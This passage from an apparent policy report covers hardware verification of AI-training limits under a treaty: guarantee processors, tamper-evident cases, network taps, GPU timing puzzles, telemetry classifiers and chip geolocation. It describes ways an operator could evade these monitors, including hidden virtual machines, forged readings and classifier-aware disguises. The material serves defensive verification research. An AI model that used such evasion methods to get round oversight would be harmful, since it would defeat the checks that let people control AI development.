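3. The operator loads the signed code, and the guarantee processor installs it after checking the four signatures.
4. The states issue a licence that is valid for three months and names the oldest acceptable version of the rules.
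5. If the operator does not load a new licence in time, or keeps a version that is too old, the guarantee processor stops the accelerator.

The operator can carry the licence into the building by hand, so the accelerator does not need an internet connection. But four states could withhold a licence to put pressure on the fifth. To limit that power, Petrie and Aarne consider a minimum set of rules that nobody can revoke, under which the chip would always run at reduced speed. If those rules contained a security flaw, though, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation. The signing states could also secretly approve a second version. Signatures prove that the states signed an update, but proving that they did not sign another would probably require evidence from every device that holds a signing key.

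### Trusting the guarantee processor

The guarantee processor is also a chip that someone has to make, so it too could contain a hidden trojan. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be open, so that anyone can study it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They mention OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, as a possible foundation, and Ansari also names Caliptra, another such design. These designs would be a starting point for functions such as secure boot and signing. A guarantee processor would also need to be fast enough to repeat samples of AI work, and it would need access to the accelerator's data and enough memory for months of logs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing it would take 10 to 40 person-years.

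Even if a design is open, the chip the factory makes may differ from it. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest two further precautions. One is to run some or all of the checks on an FPGA, whose regular structure may be easier to inspect. The parties could also configure the FPGA in different but equivalent ways, which would make it hard for a manufacturer to know where to put a trojan. The other is to use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result, so that two processors could outvote a third that contained a trojan. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that extra processors may give an attacker more ways to sabotage the accelerator.

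Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures power at high resolution. Researchers could use it to test how a separate device collects evidence about an accelerator, but a power sensor does not read or control the accelerator's data, which a full guarantee processor would do.

### A case that reveals tampering

The case has to stop the operator from bypassing the guarantee processor or stealing its keys. Visible signs of tampering may be enough to verify past use, but to enforce a rule, the case has to disable the accelerator as soon as someone tampers with it. Otherwise, an operator willing to cheat openly could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the accelerator.

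A device can detect a break-in by monitoring the electrical resistance of a fine wire mesh embedded in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes the resistance, and the device then erases its keys. It might also use a charged capacitor to send a destructive voltage through the accelerator. The sensors need a battery to keep working when the power is off.

The mesh could also serve as a physically unclonable function, with the device calculating its secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the device can no longer calculate the key. This protection works even without a battery. Petrie and Aarne note that calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The key also passes through ordinary circuits when the device uses it, and a skilled attacker might read it there with a fine probe or a laser.

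Heat makes the case harder to seal. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the case has to let air or liquid through without letting tools in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that has no straight path through it, and using radio waves to detect any change in the foam's shape. They cite a prototype that detects intrusions by radio, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes.

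A case around a whole rack would be quicker to develop than one for each chip. But technicians would have to open it whenever a chip failed, unless the rack contained spares. Existing high-security cases protect small devices that store cryptographic keys. In April 2025, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the relevant US standard, according to Petrie and Aarne. They knew of no public break of any of the four, but thought that a state could probably defeat the best cases available. The cost per device is unknown, which matters because a prover would need to open many of them. Specialists at a workshop described by O'Gara and colleagues also listed protection against states as an open problem.

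### Sharing only the simple parts

The second answer is Cankaya's network-tap design, in which each side's processor checks the other's. Cankaya recommends that researchers give low priority to chips that two rivals can both trust. Shared parts, such as glass splitters, should be easy to swap so that either side can remove one at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

Cankaya's design is similar to the one Kowitt and colleagues made for warheads, since both limit joint trust to parts that people can examine. But the warhead circuit does the entire measurement with such parts, while Cankaya leaves the calculations to complex chips and relies on comparing the results.

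The verifier must be able to trust its own processor while it sits in the prover's building, which Cankaya concedes is difficult. A device that receives fast optical signals contains a complex signal processor, and a state may need years to secure the supply chain for such parts even for its own use. The prover could also buy copies of the equipment and practise attacks on them in secret. To succeed in the real data centre, however, it would have to make the verifier's device produce false records that passed later examinations. Cankaya does not expect seals and sensors alone to prevent such tampering in the near future, and assumes that cameras or guards will watch the equipment continuously.

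### Time, cost and control

| | Jointly trusted device (flexHEG) | Separate devices with compared results |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides must trust | The guarantee processor, its case and its supply chain | Splitters, one-way links and enclosures |
| Time to deploy | 2 to 4 years if it is easy to fit; 3.7 to 7.9 years if built into new chips | Weeks or months is the aim; the main tap design is untested |
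| Installed accelerators | Possible with a replacement network card or other add-on | Intended for them, though copper links remain a gap |
| Acceptable cost | 1 to 2% normally, more if regulation requires it | Under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1% |
| Control over the chips | Can block forbidden work | Can only detect it |
| Work left to people | Watching manufacture, inspecting cases and supervising repairs | Guarding the site continuously and inspecting parts |

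In their longer flexHEG estimate, Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years for manufacturers to add the device to all leading accelerators, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become useless for frontier development. If manufacturers had started in October 2026, the second period would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the rest of the decade.

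An add-on would be ready sooner than a circuit built into the chip. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because other manufacturers can supply it and much of the traffic between accelerators passes through it. The card could also read the accelerator's memory, but those readings pass through other components, so a skilled operator might falsify them. An add-on is also easier to disconnect than a circuit inside the chip. Large cloud companies already use their own network hardware, and changing it would be expensive for them.

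Cankaya requires deployment within weeks or months, which rules out technology that nobody has yet validated. Most of the parts for a tap are on sale, but nobody has tested a complete system, so deployment could take much longer than buying the parts.

If each of the 10,000 accelerators costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and building, the total is $400 million. Cankaya's limit of 10 per cent would be $40 million, and the ideal of 1 per cent would be $4 million. The earlier estimates for taps at the edge of the data centre, on storage links and on optical links add up to between 0.5 and 2 per cent. This is well below the limit but may exceed the ideal, and it excludes guards, the sealed environment and any copper links.

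Petrie and Aarne set targets for flexHEG's overhead but give no price for the device. They would accept an extra 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary use, 5 per cent if regulations required the device, and 20 per cent with strong political support. Encryption alone could use a noticeable share of that overhead. They calculate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, although dedicated circuits could do this more efficiently. They also estimate that an outside team could develop a working version of flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million.

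The main advantage of flexHEG is enforcement. A guarantee processor could halt a forbidden training run, while a network tap can only reveal the run and so deter a state that fears exposure. Petrie and colleagues argue that enforcement matters against terrorists who do not care about punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. But it may also make states less willing to sign a treaty, because each would have to let others help decide whether its chips keep working. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for one party to be able to disable chips remotely. Requiring signatures from several parties would spread that power, but a state might still fear being outvoted.

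### What each side can reply

Critics of flexHEG can object that even the best enclosure only protects a processor that nobody can prove can be trusted. Arms-control researchers spent thirty years on much simpler devices without reaching agreement. The best reply is that the parties do not need a perfect chip. If each enclosure held three processors from different countries, a cheat would have to corrupt two of them, in thousands of accelerators, without anyone noticing. This applies the idea of comparing separate devices inside a single enclosure. The reply is persuasive if the manufacturers are truly independent, but all three processors would depend on the same enclosure and receive the same data from the accelerator.

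Supporters of flexHEG can object that comparing outside devices makes verification depend on what leaves a group of chips. Work that stays inside may escape notice, and a state that has decided to leave the treaty can ignore the alarms. Cankaya can answer that a state trying to cheat secretly must avoid every check for as long as the work lasts, and that accelerators already in use need some form of verification now. This is a strong argument for starting with taps, but it does not address a state willing to cheat openly.

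A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that the parties would still need a chip-tracking method that they both trusted to rule out secret data centres. Cankaya agreed and treated this as a separate problem.

The two approaches could also be used one after the other. Petrie and Aarne would use software in existing trusted execution environments while more trustworthy hardware is being developed, and would add sensors, seals and intelligence work to make up for the weaknesses of those environments. Compared taps could also serve until then, without depending on the chip vendors' keys.

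### How ready the pieces are

Ansari rates 20 hardware measures on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" measures have working systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" measures need engineering but no fundamental research. Measures that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" measures have no clear route to implementation.

| Measure | Ansari's rating |
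|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Registry of AI chips | Near-term |
| Verifiable claims from flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

The power-measuring prototype lacks most of the full flexHEG device's functions, so it does not contradict flexHEG's rating. Joint approval of training runs scores lowest partly because nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what should happen if one signatory fails to respond. Jointly signed flexHEG licences would face the same questions.

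The 20 measures do not include network taps. A tap at the edge of a data centre might count as near-term under Ansari's definitions, since its main components exist and the remaining work is mostly engineering. The full system, with taps between chips and a sealed environment for rerunning jobs, looks closer to "requires R&D".

Both approaches would rely heavily on physical inspection, which Ansari considers ready for use but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Ansari also cites Brundage and co-authors, whose framework for auditing AI has four levels of assurance. The highest combines short-notice inspections, hardware checks, destructive tests of sample devices, and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. Brundage and co-authors judge that such audits are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

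## How can hidden computation be found when every record is genuine?

Suppose the prover submits a valid report for each of its 10,000 accelerators, and every declared job that the verifier samples passes re-execution. The prover could still be training a model in secret, because each record covers only one job or one set of software. A small share of the chips would be enough. Gloria Z considers a data centre of this size in which each accelerator does 10¹⁵ operations a second. One per cent of its capacity is 10¹⁷ operations a second, and

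10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets its strict threshold for training at 10²⁴ operations. The prover could reach it in about four months using unrecorded capacity.

No verifier can account for every second of every chip, so Gloria Z treats completeness as an upper limit on undeclared work. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 278,000 accelerator-hours, and 10,000 accelerators provide 87.6 million a year. To rule out one such run a year, the verifier has to account for about 99.7 per cent of that time. Energy totals alone are much too imprecise for this. Even the lowest limit that Kimpson and colleagues calculated, about 6 per cent of capacity, would allow 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days.

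### Where work can go unrecorded

Some of the hidden work may run on chips that the verifier knows about. A server's hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine next to the one running the approved software. The second machine could take one of the server's eight accelerators, or use all of them while the first is idle. The processor isolates the two machines, so the approved software cannot detect the second one, and its attestation report stays valid. Asking every server for a report therefore does not reveal the hidden work.

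Hidden work can also share a chip with declared work. Kimpson recorded two ways this can happen on an H200. In time-sharing, training and inference take turns. In co-location, both programs stay loaded and the driver switches rapidly between them, with training's share of the time set to a quarter, a half or three-quarters.

The prover may also have undeclared chips, in a locked room or another country. These chips produce no reports, so the verifier has to learn about them in some other way.

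### Balancing the books on known chips

For known chips, the verifier can compare the chip-hours available with those accounted for in the prover's declarations. Over 30 days, the 10,000 accelerators provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If workload certificates cover 6.6 million and the prover attributes another 0.5 million to idling and repairs, then 0.1 million (1.4 per cent) remain unexplained.

A dishonest prover can make these figures balance by overstating how long its jobs take. If a job takes 90 hours and the certificate lists 100, the prover has ten hours for something else. A verifier can detect this by re-running the job and measuring how long it should take. But an honest operator may also exceed that time by running the job inefficiently, and Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency of a given job as an open research problem.

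A signed counter on the chip would avoid part of this difficulty. It would count the operations of every virtual machine, so work in a second one would push the count above the declared total. However, the secure counters described earlier are still proposals, and detailed counts can leak secrets. Gloria Z cites attacks that used performance counters to learn about data inside a TEE. A verifier that needs only monthly totals could probably reduce this risk by having the chip release only those totals.

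### Puzzles that a busy chip answers late

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that would be useful even if the verifier trusted neither the server nor the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle containing fresh random numbers, checks the answer and measures how long it took. A GPU that is secretly doing other work should take longer.

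| Puzzle | What the GPU has to do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try inputs until one has a hash below a target | General-purpose circuits and memory |
| Repeated squaring | Work through a long chain of steps, each of which needs the previous result | General-purpose circuits |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large random matrices | Tensor cores, the circuits that do most AI arithmetic |
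| Memory test | Hash random data that the verifier stored on the GPU earlier | Whether the data are still in the GPU's memory |

The verifier needs to check the answers with little computation. For matrix products, it can use Freivalds' algorithm. To test whether *C* = *AB*, it picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less work than multiplying *A* by *B*. A wrong *C* passes one round with a probability of at most one half, so it passes all five rounds that the researchers used with a probability of at most 1 in 32.

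On an NVIDIA T4, an older and smaller GPU, the hash search slowed down when a language model with 1.1 billion parameters ran at the same time, and slowed more with a model of about 7 billion. On an H100, larger models also delayed the matrix puzzle more. But luck affects how long these two puzzles take, so the verifier has to average many answers. The times for repeated squaring varied less.

The memory test gave the clearest result. The researchers filled 60 of an H100 GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data. To answer a challenge, the GPU has to read the data in an unpredictable order. If the prover has moved data to the server's main memory to make room for a hidden model, that data has to come back over a slower link. This adds a delay roughly equal to the amount of data moved divided by the link's speed, so 20 gigabytes over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second would add 0.4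 seconds. In 550 measurements, response times with and without moved data differed by more than 350 milliseconds. A model of 72 billion parameters did not fit beside the stored data and caused a visible delay.

The challenges arrived after random waits of up to two minutes, so at least one would arrive during any hidden job that displaced the data for much longer than that. Between challenges, the test used almost no power and barely slowed a declared language model, whereas the other puzzles ran continuously, drawing power and slowing the model. The test occupies 60 gigabytes of memory, which is available on a chip that the prover has declared idle but not on one serving a large model. For busy chips, Gloria Z suggests asking for a quick calculation on the declared model's own weights. A timely answer would show that those weights were loaded, though a smaller hidden job might still fit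 beside them.

Monfared and colleagues present their puzzles as indicators of use, not as proofs, and do not give rates of false alarms or missed detections. Any GPU of the right type can also answer the puzzles. Their design includes a fingerprint based on rounding differences, but it identifies the type of GPU, not the individual chip. A prover with some undeclared H100s could use them to answer the puzzles while using the declared ones for training.

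### Readings from the operator's own chip

NVIDIA's GPUs already report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic to the server. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that recognises training from nine such readings, taken once a second. The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including 421 runs of disguised training. The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows correctly and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of windows that contained no training.

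The researchers then spent five rounds inventing new disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. In the last round, they designed disguises by studying the classifier. One disguise trained only while a copy of the classifier put the probability of training below 30 per cent. Another placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training took up less than half of each. These tactics evaded the existing classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on some of them, the classifier caught between 43 and 87 per cent of unseen disguises of the same kind.

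Rahman and Tajdari compare this last round to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. Under a treaty, the prover might normally have access to the classifier, because it would want to examine any software that could be used to accuse it. But serious training needs many chips, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several GPUs, even when it had not seen the disguise before. The largest of these tests used eight GPUs.

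All these figures hold only if the readings are true. Rahman and Tajdari say the chip must protect its readings from alteration and sign them with a nonce, and that secure boot must protect the monitoring software. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this dependence by using the verifier's own current probe.

| Method | Does it rely on the operator's chip to report honestly? | How the prover might still cheat |
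|---|---|---|
| Signed usage counter | Yes | Falsify the count, or overstate declared jobs to match it |
| Classifier using the GPU's readings | Yes | Forge the readings, or disguise the training |
| Timing and memory challenges | No | Have an undeclared chip answer |
| Verifier's power meter or current probe | No | Bypass the instrument, or imitate the power pattern of declared work |
| Network tap | No | Keep the work and its results inside the tapped area |

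### Chips that nobody declared

To find undeclared chips, the verifier needs a list of chips that does not come from the prover, and the obvious source is the supply chain. If manufacturers' records show that the prover received 10,600 accelerators and it declares 10,000, it has to explain the other 600. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so new chips should be considerably easier to track than those already sold. But smuggled chips may have left no records, and states might stockpile chips before an agreement begins or refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres.

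Inspectors can compare the list with what is in the racks, but serial numbers alone are weak evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to smuggle servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works. A stronger check is to switch on a sample of chips and have them prove their identity with their keys, which a non-working replica cannot do.

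Video inspections are cheaper, but an operator could replace the camera feed with an AI-generated one. The inspector can make this harder by asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

The verifier could also choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. If the owner had secretly moved 500 of its 10,000 registered chips abroad, a request for 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. But the study they cite found a replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, or 45 of the 10,000 chips, so requesting 60 chips would more than double that year's swaps.

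None of these checks finds a chip that is missing from every list. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where its focus on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. It has since used a broader range of information about each state as a whole.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip with its own key can also help to show where it is. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a nonce, and the chip signs it and replies. Since no signal travels faster than light,

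distance ≤ ½ × signal speed × round-trip time.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of fibre. A reply after 6 milliseconds puts the chip within about 600 kilometres. The prover can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

Real networks add delays, so the verifier has to accept slower replies, which gives a cheat time to relay a reply from elsewhere. *5G CATS* (2026) examines location checks over mobile networks, where honest round trips took about 27 to 57 milliseconds. If the verifier accepted the slowest of these, a cheat with the fastest connection would have 30 milliseconds to spare, enough for a relay over 3,000 kilometres of fibre. A low-latency service reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds in simulation, and the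 check then rejected every attempt to use a 300-kilometre relay.

Ordinary internet measurements can be just as coarse. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a test with 30 measuring points, where the tightest limit placed a rented GPU within 3,168 kilometres of one of them. The measurements ruled out 9 of 11 false locations. Such measurements might be enough to show that a GPU is not on the claimed continent, but often not that it is outside the claimed country. More measuring points close to the data centre would help.

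Petrie and colleagues note that this method only requires a chip to prove its identity, so existing chips could use it. But a stolen key defeats it, as it does any signed location report. The method also fails while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse, and an undeclared chip never responds. If a registered chip stops responding, the verifier at least knows which chip to ask about.

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and NVIDIA is working on its own. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a more secure version, based on flexHEG, would take one to two years to develop, then a year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

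By the end of 2026, the United States was close to legally requiring an anti-smuggling mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department impose this requirement. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders then approved it for the final version, which Congress had not yet passed by early December. NVIDIA also announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are for US government audits.

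The law might not require location checks by signal delay. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The act also covers only chips that go abroad, so it would not help a foreign inspectorate check an American data centre.

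### Six layers of evidence

Each method leaves gaps, so the verifier has to combine several. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers. The table applies them to the undeclared training run on 500 accelerators.

| Layer | How it might reveal the run | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The certificates do not account for all the chips' time | A stolen key or a flaw in the firmware |
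| Network taps | Recorded data match no declared job | Work that sends nothing past a tap |
| Analogue sensors, with re-execution | The building uses more power than the declared jobs should need | A bypass cable, or false job descriptions |
| Whistleblowers | An engineer reports the run | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews with staff | Two employees give conflicting accounts | Staff who lie well |
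| National intelligence | An agency intercepts a message about the run | Good secrecy, or evidence that the agency cannot show to others |

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could also expose a secret data centre, where the verifier has no instruments. These methods are the closest to being ready, although Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. Baker's group thinks each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, but expects that a determined prover could get around the layers that use devices until researchers make substantial progress.

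### Shared faults

Suppose the verifier uses three checks and each misses 30 per cent of cheating. If the misses are independent, all three fail together only

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent

of the time. But if a single fault is responsible for every miss, the checks all fail in the same cases, and together they still miss 30 per cent.

Most real combinations would fall somewhere in between. Suppose that in 10 per cent of cases the prover can exploit a fault that defeats all three checks, and that otherwise they fail independently. Each check then has to miss about 22 per cent of the remaining cases to give the same 30 per cent overall. The three together miss

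0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222³ = 11 per cent,

or four times as much as three independent checks. A fourth check with the same weakness would lower this only to 10.2 per cent. An unrelated check that caught just half of all cheating would lower it to 5.5 per cent, so the verifier may gain more from a mediocre check of a different kind than from another good one of the same kind.

Several of the checks described so far share weaknesses. Workload certificates, signed counters and location replies could all depend on one vendor's keys and firmware, so they may not be separate evidence. If the list of chips leaves out 500 accelerators, nobody will request a report, a location or a memory test from them. A room with its own generator and network cable would escape both the power meters and the taps. Advance notice weakens both inspections and interviews, because the prover can move equipment and rehearse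 its staff. Power accounting and re-execution both rely on the prover's descriptions of its jobs.

The verifier can reduce these dependencies by buying meters and taps from different suppliers, keeping its own list of chips and choosing inspection dates at random. It should also have a test team try to evade all the checks at once, to estimate how often they fail together. Testing each check separately would not reveal a shared fault. Gloria Z points out that with enough independent checks, a cheating operator has to keep its false accounts consistent across all of them.

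### What an unexplained mismatch means

More checks also mean more false alarms. At the rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, if none of 10,000 accelerators were training, their classifier would still flag about 306 of them in any 30-second window. If 1 per cent were training, it would flag about 99 of those along with 303 that were not, so only about one alarm in four would be correct. Repeating the test may not help much, because the same harmless program could set it off every time.

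An unexplained mismatch therefore means only that two accounts of the same chips conflict. The verifier's own data may be wrong. In the internet measurements described above, one of 169 probes recorded an impossibly fast reply because its operator had registered the wrong location. The researchers discarded it by looking for the position that agreed with the most measurements.

Hardware errors can also look like cheating. A single flipped bit in memory can change the result of a training segment, so an honest record may fail re-execution, but it can't explain thousands of missing accelerator-hours. Random flips should be rare and scattered over many chips. If one chip keeps producing errors, inspectors can give it a job with a known answer and see whether it fails again.

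A power failure should leave matching signs in several places. Suppose the records from one row of 400 accelerators stop from 01:00 to 04:00, and the prover blames a power failure. If the chips were off, the row meter should read close to zero and the cooling water should stop warming. If the meter still reads 412 kW, the chips were probably working. The logging software may have crashed, but the verifier still has no record of 1,200 accelerator-hours. One such gap is harmless, but 232 of them in a year would be enough for 10²⁴ operations. The parties should therefore keep a running total of unexplained time and agree on a limit. A plausible cause shouldn't be enough to excuse a gap, because the prover could arrange one.

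Proof of hidden work may not be enough to identify who was responsible. Rahman and Tajdari consider a cloud customer who disguises training so that the cloud company won't notice it. An employee or an intruder could do the same. A treaty could hold the prover responsible for everything on its chips, but the other parties would probably respond differently to a deceived company than to a government programme.

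Automatic penalties are risky when honest equipment sometimes fails. *5G CATS* found that erasing a chip's key after one late reply would disable honest hardware, even if 99.9 per cent of honest replies met the cut-off. It proposes short leases instead, so that a late reply only pauses the chip until it passes the next check. Baker and colleagues also suggest starting with mild responses and escalating from there. The steps for the row with the missing records might be as follows.

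1. The prover explains the gap within two days and supplies logs that match its earlier commitments.
2. A trusted cluster re-runs jobs from the affected chips, including some from just before and after the gap.
3. Inspectors arrive at short notice to examine the seals, trace the cables and check the chips' keys.
4. If the gap is still unexplained, the prover switches off the row until the investigation ends.

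The parties need to agree on these steps before the first alarm, because each step discloses more than the last. Otherwise, a verifier could use a trivial mismatch to demand secrets, and a prover could reject every request as spying. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. The prover would then gain nothing by withholding the evidence.

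If the parties stop trusting the monitoring altogether, Barnett sees two options that would demand more of the prover. It could give the verifier full visibility into what its chips run, or it could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. Switching them off would also end their use for permitted inference.
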